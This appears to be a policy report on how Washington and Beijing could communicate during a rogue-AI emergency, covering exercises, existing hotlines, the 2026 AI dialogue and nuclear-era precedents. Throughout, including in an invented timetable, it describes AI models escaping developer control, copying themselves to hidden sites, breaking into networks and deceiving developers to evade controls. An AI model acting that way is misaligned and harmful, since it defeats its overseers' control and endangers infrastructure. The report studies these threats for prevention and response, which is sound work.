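### What can an exercise establish?

Exercises are good at exposing missing preparations. If former senior officials spend two hours looking for a way to shut down infected robots and can't find one, the government should check whether it has one. Officials need only one run to see that question, and they can answer it without another game.

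Exercises are much worse for estimating how likely a decision is. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to cooperate with China against the rogue AI. If only half of all similar groups would want this, four groups picked at random would still all want it about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). If 80 percent would, that rises to about 41 percent (0.8⁴). Four matching results therefore can't establish whether the view is nearly universal or just common. RAND's groups also weren't a random sample, since it invited people who worked on AI policy or whose agencies AI might affect, along with others who had shown an interest in the subject.

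Running more exercises would reduce the effect of chance but wouldn't correct assumptions that all the exercises share. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of simulations in all. If every exercise has an American team and a Chinese government that is absent or imaginary, even a thousand of them can't establish what Beijing would do.

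Designers can learn more about causes by changing one part of a scenario and keeping the rest the same. Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied how accurate a new AI weapon was, how well its crew was trained, and whether China wanted to escalate. Only the last had a detectable effect among the human teams. RAND is considering a similar test in Robot Insurgency, letting players in some runs trace the attack quickly. If those players made fewer plans to confront China, that would be a better argument for funding attribution than players saying they needed it.

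No exercise design can reproduce the stakes of a real crisis. The deaths in Los Angeles were fictional, and the players went home afterwards. Real leaders might be more careful because people had actually died, or more aggressive because voters were demanding revenge.

### Two fictional scenarios

Written scenarios are even less useful as evidence than exercises, because a writer chooses every government's moves. They can suggest possibilities that planners have overlooked, but they give no reason to think any of those possibilities more likely.

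The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is fiction set mainly in 2027. A rogue AI offers its services to dozens of governments. Washington threatens to publicly condemn those that harbour it, expel their diplomats and restrict trade, but does not threaten force. As a reward for cooperation, it sets aside 15 percent of American AI computing power for countries that let American inspectors into their large data centres, and it opens its own to foreign inspectors. Its closest allies accept. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, India and Brazil, refuse and start using the AI because they fear the United States will leave them behind.

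In this story, other countries threaten the United States with force over the AI it still controls. Some threaten to bomb American data centres unless Washington stops developing more advanced systems. Iranian drones then hit an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, which Iran calls a defensive act. Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further, and by the end of the year the main powers have signed a treaty that temporarily shuts down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power.

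Iranian drones did hit data centres in the Emirates in March 2026, for different reasons, but the nuclear warning is fictional. The story ends peacefully largely because a trustworthy American AI persuades Washington to negotiate and the rogue AI prefers a bargain to a war. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project found the sequence "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he said such things happen quite often in the project's own exercises. He thought the United States might have kept racing instead, or that a world war might have followed.

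In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, Ånestrand (2025) imagines many rogue AIs spreading from mid-2026. Governments decide that closing most data centres would cost too much. They track the most harmful AIs first, monitor computing power and make cloud companies check their customers' identities. American AI systems help US allies, and Chinese ones help China's partners. The two countries keep attacking each other's computers, and some of the rogue AIs are cyberweapons that states released.

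In Ånestrand's Rogue Replication Timeline, cooperation between the United States and China grows because constant crises keep the public and politicians worried. The two governments don't need to trust each other to begin, since each can start by hunting the AIs that are harming its own side. A more dangerous AI later pushes them into closer collaboration, and the world settles into two "half-worlds" of similar power under a treaty.

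The two stories differ mainly in who benefits from the AI. In the first, many governments want to host it, so American threats split the world into camps. In the second, rogue AIs do so much damage that both rivals gain by suppressing them. American officials in the invented case would therefore need to find out early whether the host government sees the AI as a danger or an asset, because an offer of engineers would appeal only to a government that wanted to get rid of it.

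## How can Washington and Beijing talk in an AI emergency?

Washington and Beijing can talk through a telephone line between their leaders, another between their defence ministries, regular military meetings and their embassies. In September 2026 they also agreed to create a line for AI incidents, which officials were still setting up in mid-November. The older channels have worked when both governments wanted to talk. In several crises, though, Chinese officials left American calls unanswered or cancelled talks to show their anger.

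### The channels that already exist

Six general channels could carry a message about a rogue AI, though nobody designed any of them for that purpose.

| Channel | Purpose | Users | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' line (1998) | Urgent talks between heads of state | The two presidents | In place; the presidents also met in May, September and November |
| Defence telephone link (2008) | Calls about military incidents and crises | Defence ministers and senior commanders | In place, but either side can decline a call |
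| Military maritime talks (1998) | Preventing accidents between ships and aircraft | Naval and air officers | Met in May and November |
| Notification agreements (2014) | Advance word of major military activities | Defence ministries | Voluntary |
| Cyber line (2015) | Urgent questions about cybercrime cases | Law enforcement and security officials | The dialogue behind it stopped meeting after 2017 |
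| Embassies | Any subject | Ambassadors and their staff | Open |

In the hypothetical case, only the two countries' leaders could give the most important assurances. An American president could promise that a missile was not aimed at China, and Xi could promise to hold his forces back. But leaders choose when to take calls. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin waited about a week before speaking to President Clinton.

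The defence telephone link connects people who know where the ships and missiles are, but officials normally arrange calls in advance. A missile may take only 20 minutes to arrive, so a call would have to start before the launch to be useful.

The maritime talks are the busiest of the military channels. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), officers from both countries met in Hawaii in late May and in Shanghai from November 18 to 20. In Shanghai they reviewed how well crews had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for 2027. Officers who have met may find it easier to believe each other's messages during an incident, although meetings like these can't settle one as it happens.

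The notification agreements cover topics such as new defence policy papers and the observation of exercises. They do not cover missile launches, which Beijing would most want to be told about before a strike on its neighbour.

The cyber hotline is the closest precedent for the AI incident channel, because a break-in by an AI agent looks at first like any other hack. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to set up the hotline in 2015 so that senior officials could take up requests for help with cybercrime that their staff had not resolved. Once the ministers responsible stopped meeting, there was little to keep it in regular use.

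Embassies are slow but hard to cut off completely. An ambassador can hand over documents, answer questions about them and come back the next morning with more.

### Who answered in earlier crises

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, where Chinese authorities detained its crew of 24. The leaders' line and the maritime talks had both existed for three years, but American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone senior by phone.

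After that, the embassy handled most of the negotiations. Ambassador Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral, negotiated with the Chinese foreign ministry and signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without verbal clearance. The wording let Beijing tell its public that the United States had apologized and let Washington deny it. China released the crew after 11 days. That was a good result for a dispute that did not get worse while the diplomats argued over wording, but a rogue AI might keep copying itself during a negotiation that long.

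After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled a planned call between theatre commanders, meetings of defence policy officials and the maritime talks. It also suspended cooperation on unrelated subjects such as drugs and climate change. It did not suspend the defence telephone link, so the two ministers could still have used it. But China had shown that it would give up contact about military accidents to punish Washington for something else.

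The balloon incident of early 2023 is closer to an AI emergency, because the two governments disagreed about whether it was an accident. When a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, Beijing expressed regret and described it as a civilian airship blown off course, while Washington called it a surveillance craft. An American fighter shot it down on February 4. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart that day, and Beijing refused. The Chinese defense ministry later said that shooting down the balloon had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two countries' diplomats kept talking, and the most senior met in Munich two weeks later.

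Officials who answer a hotline can share only what they know. President Biden later said that Xi had not known about the balloon's course. If Biden was right, a Chinese minister who had taken Austin's call might have had little to tell him. Washington could face the same problem. When OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal, the American government could not have explained the intrusion to anyone, because OpenAI had not yet discovered it.

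Contact has also worked. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an imminent American attack. General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to tell him that no attack was coming. He called again in January 2021, two days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol. Milley had known Li for years, which probably helped, and his message was one Li wanted to hear.

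American officials tend to see a hotline as a safety measure that matters most when relations are worst. Chinese officials have more often treated contact as part of the relationship, to be reduced when they object to the other side's conduct. Some Chinese analysts also suspect that crisis lines encourage American ships and aircraft to operate close to China by making it safer to do so. A Chinese officer who answers a call may be unable to say much until political leaders have told him the official position.

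These reasons apply to some calls in an AI emergency more than others. China would hurt itself by not answering if Washington called to warn that an American model had escaped and was attacking power stations. But Beijing might refuse a call announcing a strike on China's neighbour, to avoid appearing to consent. The record therefore gives more reason for pessimism about the second call than the first.

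Military contact has recovered since Biden and Xi agreed to restore it in November 2023. Chinese officials wrote in their list of outcomes from the September 2026 summit that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Global Times reported that a working group on the subject held its fourth meeting in Washington on November 2 and 3. In the invented case, this memorandum could matter more than the AI incident channel, because the greatest danger is that Chinese officers misread a missile.

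In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use the maritime talks as their model for AI. They conclude that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. The maritime talks have lasted since 1998, with interruptions. But Beijing cancelled them in 2022 even though they met all three conditions reasonably well.

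### Why the Geneva talks disappointed

At their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Biden and Xi restored military contact and agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met only once, in Geneva on May 14, 2024.

The American side wanted to talk about technical dangers, but the Chinese delegation treated the fear of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to American export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in an interview for the article that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

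Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* puts much of the blame on who attended. In its account, Washington sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted to politics and trade. That explanation is probably too simple, because the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists China's science, industry and internet ministries among the participants. Beijing's side did lack technical leadership. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, it was led by the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, whose diplomats have good reason to treat AI as another dispute with Washington.

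The two governments also seem to have wanted different things from the meeting. Beijing apparently treated the dialogue as part of the whole relationship. From that point of view, it was reasonable to raise export controls, which were damaging the relationship more than rogue AI was. Washington wanted to use the dialogue to manage particular risks, and for that purpose discussing export controls wasted the experts' time.

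This difference would matter in an emergency. An American official might call Beijing to ask for the network addresses of some infected machines. If the person who answered had instructions to discuss the relationship as a whole, they might respond by asking about chips.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They spoke only about that decision, but some accounts make the agreement sound broader. *Fears of an AI breakthrough*, for example, describes an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which would also include the systems that detect missiles and pass on orders.

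The Lima statement rules out a machine that launches nuclear missiles by itself. It permits AI that analyses radar signals, estimates where a missile is heading or recommends a response. A president who has a few minutes to decide may have little else to rely on. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise to keep humans involved in the steps that inform such a decision as well as those that carry it out. China has not joined that promise. The Lima statement also did not provide for inspections, and it is hard to imagine how either country could check the software in the other's command centres.

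The statement is still useful. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI. It would also give them common ground if a rogue AI got into a military network. Each could ask the other to confirm that people still controlled its nuclear weapons, and neither could call the question an insult, although the statement created no way to ask quickly.

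Little followed at first. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results of the talks modest. Sullivan said he urged the incoming Trump team to continue them, but according to Asia Society, neither the Geneva channel nor Center's position at the State Department survived the change of administration, mainly because of how the channel had been staffed. An emergency line that depends on a few appointees could disappear the same way after any presidential election.

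### Why the talks resumed in 2026

By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, AI models had given both governments a more practical reason to talk. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale.

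Chinese officials could no longer dismiss such dangers as theoretical, since Chinese banks also depend on software with undiscovered flaws. They also had a new reason for unease, because American companies owned the models that found the flaws. Brookings lists China's access to American models among the questions the talks would have to settle.

China's foreign ministry announced on May 19 that the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had not formally announced it by then, though Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it informally (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). In July, sources told Reuters that Bessent would lead the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected the first meeting to produce little beyond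 basic terms, such as a definition of a frontier AI model (one of the most advanced models available) (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

That meeting took place in the United States in September, during the trade negotiations before Xi's state visit. Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (The China–US AI dialogue begins). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Chinese officials called it "candid, in-depth and constructive".

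Putting these two men in charge fixed one weakness of the Geneva talks. Both are senior enough to reach their presidents quickly, and they already know each other from the trade talks. But neither has a background in computer security or nuclear warning, and because they also chair the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI dialogue. The trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. After what Beijing did in 2022, Washington can't assume that Beijing would keep the AI dialogue separate from trade disputes.

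### One agreement in two versions

Xi's visit to Washington ended on September 25. The White House published its account that evening in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the passage on AI from each.

| | White House | State Council |
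|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Have they begun? | The countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New line | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one "for AI incidents" |

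The two governments' statements are almost identical in substance. Both wrote in September that they had agreed to establish the new line, and neither claimed that it already existed.

The most visible difference is in what the two sides call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead. He wrote after the summit that Xi seemed to like the new name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It replied that China "respects the US side's wording" and continued to use its own.

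Officials in both capitals know that the two names refer to the same technology, so the difference is mostly harmless. But researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond any known to exist, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing break-in could argue that an ordinary AI agent was responsible and that the channel didn't cover it. A sentence in the channel's eventual rules saying that it covers ordinary AI agents would prevent this.

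Beijing also does not want the bilateral talks to become the main forum for making AI rules. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, asked whether the talks would be enough, said China supports the United Nations as the main channel. He described the bilateral dialogue as part of a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". Beijing seems to have treated the Geneva talks similarly, so the two sides may again want different things from the dialogue.

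### What neither version settles

Neither government defined "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash. The invented case raises the harder question of whose incident it is when an AI runs in a third country. If an American model were running on rented machines in Laos, Washington might consider the incident Laos's, while Beijing might consider it America's.

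They also did not announce who would answer, which affects what the line can do. Treasury officials could reach Bessent quickly but would have to ask someone else what a model had done to a server. An AI safety institute would understand the logs but have no authority to speak about missiles. A military command centre is staffed all night, but a message from one may frighten the recipient. Staff turnover can also make contact lists out of date. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump replaced the White House's cyber director during the autumn. Any list that named the previous director would then have been wrong.

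The two governments have also made no public commitment on how quickly to warn each other or on what the country that receives a warning should do next. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out this gap a few days before the presidents met again. Both governments would learn of most incidents from a developer, but the September texts set no deadline for a developer to tell its own government. In the Australian case, OpenAI took about a month after recording the breach to inform the affected country, a delay that a direct line between capitals would not have shortened.

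Some people in Beijing want these gaps filled. Shortly after the summit, 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (What the November talks will cover), reported a conversation with someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. 玉渊谭天, or Yuyuan Tantian, is a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. The source explained that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to get into specifics in November. The account set out three subjects:

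- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
- which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one
- a larger role for China and other countries in discussions about AI.

The second item goes beyond what Washington has asked for in public. Penalties for failing to report would make reporting over the line mandatory. Some outside proposals take the opposite approach. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary line for technical information and other channels for attacks by a state. It is unclear how far the account reflects official policy because, like a commentator, it can suggest things that the foreign ministry has not approved.

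### Where matters stood in November 2026

On November 10, Bessent told guests at the 60th anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private American organization, that Trump had directed him to establish the new dialogue to protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

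He also said the incident channel is meant to let either country promptly warn the other about serious incidents. According to EconoTimes, he meant incidents involving the warning country's own models. That would suit a case like the Hugging Face break-in, once the developer had found out what its agents had done. It fits less well when China detects an intruder and wants to ask Washington whether the intruder is American. The victim will often notice an attack first, as Hugging Face did.

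Press reports differed on whether the channel existed yet. etnet's *美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026), a Hong Kong report on the speech, suggests that the two sides could already use it. Sputnik reported that they "are establishing" it, which fits better with other reporting. A few days later, The Straits Times still described the hotline as an idea that Trump and Xi would try to bring closer to completion. According to etnet, Bessent also warned his audience not to have any illusions about the two countries' differences.

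Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but he did not say what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at the summit he had also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

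Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, because it would cover conventional attacks and perhaps large cyber operations. In the invented case, it could rule out an automatic counterattack on a country that a rogue AI had framed.

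VOA notes that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned the understanding. A Chinese commander would therefore have only an American cabinet secretary's television interview to go by, and the phrase "major military operation" could mean many different things. The Lima statement was narrower, but both governments published it. Until they publish this understanding too, it would be unwise to rely on it in a crisis.

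The next round of the AI dialogue was due the following week, on November 27. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed the date and were discussing the agenda and participants as part of the trade talks. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (What the China–US AI dialogue should discuss next) still described the meeting as scheduled for that month. These accounts predate November 27, so they don't show whether the meeting took place, what it produced or whether the incident channel has started working since.

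New US chip restrictions were an obstacle to the meeting. On November 16 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad, and two Chinese ministries objected. The same complaint had dominated the talks in Geneva. But Trump and Xi still held their own meeting three days after the new rules, and they expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

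The channel would be easier to count on once the two governments had announced who answers it and sent a first test message. Until then, an American official with evidence of a rogue AI should be ready to use the older lines at the same time. The embassy in Beijing could deliver the technical evidence while the White House asked for a call between the presidents and the Pentagon told the Chinese defence ministry which American forces were moving and why. If Beijing declined one of those calls, as it did in 2023, the other messages might still get through.

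## What procedure would make an emergency channel work?

An emergency channel would work best if AI companies had to report a loss of control before it caused harm, and if the warning to the other country included evidence that country's engineers could check. The September 2026 agreement to set up a line for AI incidents left such details open. Researchers in both countries have suggested ways to settle them, and American and Soviet officials faced similar choices when they wrote rules for nuclear accidents.

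### What companies should report to their government

Paul Triolo told VOA in October 2026 that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The main difference from nuclear weapons is that companies usually know about a failure first. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) makes this comparison with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987 to exchange arms control notices. A government knows what it has done with its own missiles, but it may know nothing about what an AI agent has done until a company reports it.

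Existing reporting laws tend to apply too late. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that under the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on the most advanced models, companies mostly have to report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, copying a model's weights out of the company counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. One exception to the harm requirement is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. In the invented case, a company whose model escaped without deceiving anyone might not have to report it until somebody was hurt.

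Gomez and colleagues propose that three events should always trigger a report, whether or not they have done harm: a model helping someone with weapons of mass destruction, its weights leaving the developer's systems, and the developer losing control of it. They borrow the idea from international health rules, which require countries to report any case of smallpox. They would also assess incidents with a common cause together. OpenAI might have benefited from such a rule, because its staff treated the messages on its server in May and July as minor.

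Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh disagree with Triolo about what should come first. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, they accept that reporting is weak in both countries but argue that waiting for it to mature could take too long. They are probably right, since a channel that carries reports of only some incidents is better than none. But neither Washington nor Beijing should take silence to mean that nothing has happened.

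### Which incidents the other country should hear about

Triolo suggested a low threshold, under which a government would give notice when an autonomous agent gained unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Australian health portal had been Chinese, the break-in would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

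The governments could use both a routine notice, due within a day, and an urgent one, due within an hour. An intrusion without serious harm would call for a routine notice, and one that shuts down a hospital would call for an urgent one. Loss of control should also be urgent, even if nobody has been harmed yet, because the AI may be copying itself. Routine notices would also help the people at each end keep the line in working order, which is why Elmgren and Koh want regular exchanges outside emergencies.

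Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divided incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. But in the first hours, the victim may not know which kind it faces. A government's duty to give notice should therefore depend on what it has seen, and it can work out the cause later.

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposes a wider list that includes unexpected behaviour by advanced models and newly found vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities would be the hardest part to agree on, because either government might hesitate to share one that its own hackers could use.

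### Who sends the message and when leaders take over

According to Asia Society, nine American bodies help govern advanced AI, but none is clearly responsible for the diplomacy, and China has a similar problem. Elmgren and Koh suggest giving the job to the State Department, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has testing agreements with the main American developers. Their Chinese counterparts would be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI, so both ends of the channel would have diplomats and engineers. Xiao would start more simply, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

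Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wants a military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He fears that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. The two proposals are compatible, since engineers can discuss infected machines on a civilian line but only officers can explain why a bomber has taken off. Existing military arrangements would have to change, however, because setting up a call on the defence telephone link takes 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh.

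Sisson told VOA that communication should quickly reach the two leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Leaders should also take over as soon as either government considers using force in another country, even if the AI has done little damage. The other side then needs a promise about what will happen next, which a duty officer can't give.

### What the message says and how the recipient knows it is real

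The first message should be short enough to send before anyone understands the incident. It could be a form with six entries:

- when and where someone first noticed the problem
- which model is involved, who made it and who is running it
- whether the operators can stop it
- the network addresses it has used
- whether the sender's government ordered the activity
- what help the sender wants, and when it will write again.

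Each answer could be "unknown". BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* reports that Jiang's hotline would let officials say whether an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution off their channel, which would prevent arguments about blame. But a government can say what it did without accusing anyone else, and Beijing would want to know that first.

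The 1987 agreement offers a model for authentication. Its technical protocol, reproduced in the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), provided for two satellite circuits and matching fax machines. A security device mixed each message with random data from a floppy disk, and each country supplied the key material through its embassy. Operators could type to each other over a secure link before sending a message, and a printer kept a record.

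The floppy disks are obsolete, but delivering encryption keys by hand makes even more sense now because a rogue AI on the internet can't intercept a diplomatic bag. An ordinary telephone call would be less secure because AI can imitate a familiar voice. The terminals should have no connection to other government networks.

### What the nuclear agreements offer

Christian Ruhl of the charity Founders Pledge proposed an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), modeled on the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, 1971). In one of his scenarios, China discovers that an AI in a third country has started accumulating money and trying to enter critical infrastructure, and calls Washington.

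In 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union also promised to consult each other if nuclear war threatened. In 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

| Nuclear rule | Would it work for AI? |
|---|---|
| 1971: report at once any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a weapon and risk war | Yes, if "incident" includes loss of control |
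| 1971: the weapon's owner must try to make it harmless | Only in part, because the developer may be unable to |
| 1971: report unidentified objects on missile-warning systems, or interference with those systems, if they could risk war | Yes, and the country reporting need not know the cause |
| 1971: give advance notice of missile launches beyond one's territory towards the other country | Yes, without changes |
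| 1973: consult urgently if relations with any country risk nuclear war | Yes, including in a dispute over a host state |
| 1986: tell countries that radiation may reach what happened, when and where | Partly, because nobody may know where the copies are |

The 1971 rule on warning systems may be the most useful, because it also applies to a country that detects a problem it did not cause. Swedish monitors detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident. An AI agreement should let either side report what it has detected and ask for an explanation.

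The duty to make a weapon harmless is harder to adapt, because a nuclear weapon belongs to one state, whereas an American model may run on a Laotian firm's rented machines. The agreement would have to require the developer's government to help the host state, for example by supplying engineers.

The 1973 agreement, reprinted in Alpha History's *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1973), comes closest to addressing a strike on a neighbour because it covers relations between either superpower and other countries. But its duty to consult doesn't make governments agree. Four months after signing the agreement, during a war in the Middle East, the United States put its forces on alert to deter the Soviet Union from sending troops.

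Ruhl also proposes that the two countries notify each other of major AI training runs. This might help prevent surprises, but companies would object to revealing their plans, and an emergency line can work without the information. The governments could leave notification for later.

### An illustration: the first 24 hours

This timetable is invented. It continues the opening case and assumes that the data centre is in Laos, that an American company trained the model, and that both governments have already agreed on the procedure.

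The local operators discover that the model has restarted from a copy they did not know about. They tell the developer, which informs Washington within an hour. In the second hour, an American duty officer sends Beijing the form, reporting that the model is out of control, that the US government did not order its intrusions and that nobody knows how many copies exist. Beijing confirms receipt without accepting any of the claims.

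Washington then sends evidence, including network addresses and times. Chinese engineers compare these with their own records and find that the same machines broke into a power company in Yunnan the night before. This confirms where the attack came from, but not that Washington is innocent. The Americans also provide digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the contents of the model's files. Chinese cloud companies can use these to look for copies without receiving the model. The search would miss any copy the AI had altered.

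By the fifth hour, officials in Washington are discussing a strike, so the presidents speak. For the next 24 hours, the American president promises not to attack Laos, and Xi promises not to send troops across the border. A promise with a time limit is easier to make because neither president has to rule out force for good. The defence ministries tell each other about movements that the other side's satellites will soon detect, such as a carrier leaving port for a planned exercise. They can do this only if they have waived the 48 hours' notice beforehand.

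In the eighth hour, the American and Chinese ambassadors visit the Laotian prime minister together to ask for permission to disconnect and examine the site. Because they come together, Laos doesn't have to fear that helping one will anger the other, and it can't rely on either for protection if it refuses. The government agrees in writing to specific measures, which don't include action by foreign troops.

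Laotian technicians first cut the network cables, so that the AI can't send out more copies of itself when the power fails, and then switch off the electricity and the backup generators. Police enter with American and Chinese engineers and seize the disks. Washington doesn't want China to take a valuable American model, and Beijing doesn't want the Americans to remove the evidence. Both countries therefore put seals on the disks, which stay in Laotian custody, and each receives a copy of the activity records.

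By the end of the day the site is offline, but other copies may exist. The presidents extend their promises while the search continues. If Laos had refused in the eighth hour, the presidents would still have had 21 hours to find another solution before either promise expired.

The first hour of the timetable is optimistic. No procedure between the two governments can start until somebody recognizes the problem, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI took far longer to do that than the timetable allows.

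### How the procedure could fail

A company may stay silent to avoid blame, and a government may do so to protect a secret. Regulators could punish late reports and treat early ones leniently. Gomez and colleagues cite a precedent in aviation, where investigators examine near misses without assigning blame. Keeping messages confidential would also help, and the 1987 agreement did so by default. Triolo thinks how long an AI channel lasts would depend on how it protects sensitive information. But Al-Sayed warns that a channel between states can obscure the developer's failures. A reporting law wouldn't help much if a government's secret cyberweapon escaped, because the government would have to admit it had built one.

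A low threshold for urgent notices produces false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only 2 of every 100 notices concern a real rogue AI. A technical check confirms 90 percent of the real cases and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the others. A notice that passes the check then has about a 27 percent chance of being real (1.8 out of 6.7). If it also passes a second, independent check of the same quality, the chance rises to about 87 percent. Officials should therefore start searching for copies after the first notice but wait for independent evidence before moving forces. However, an AI that spreads within hours may be gone before the second check is finished.

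Encryption would stop most forged messages, but it proves only that a message came from a machine with the right key. Someone who had bribed an operator or taken over the terminal could send a false warning that looked genuine. For any message about military action, the recipient should ask the sender's embassy to confirm it in person. That might take an hour, so the sender would have to allow for the delay before launching anything.

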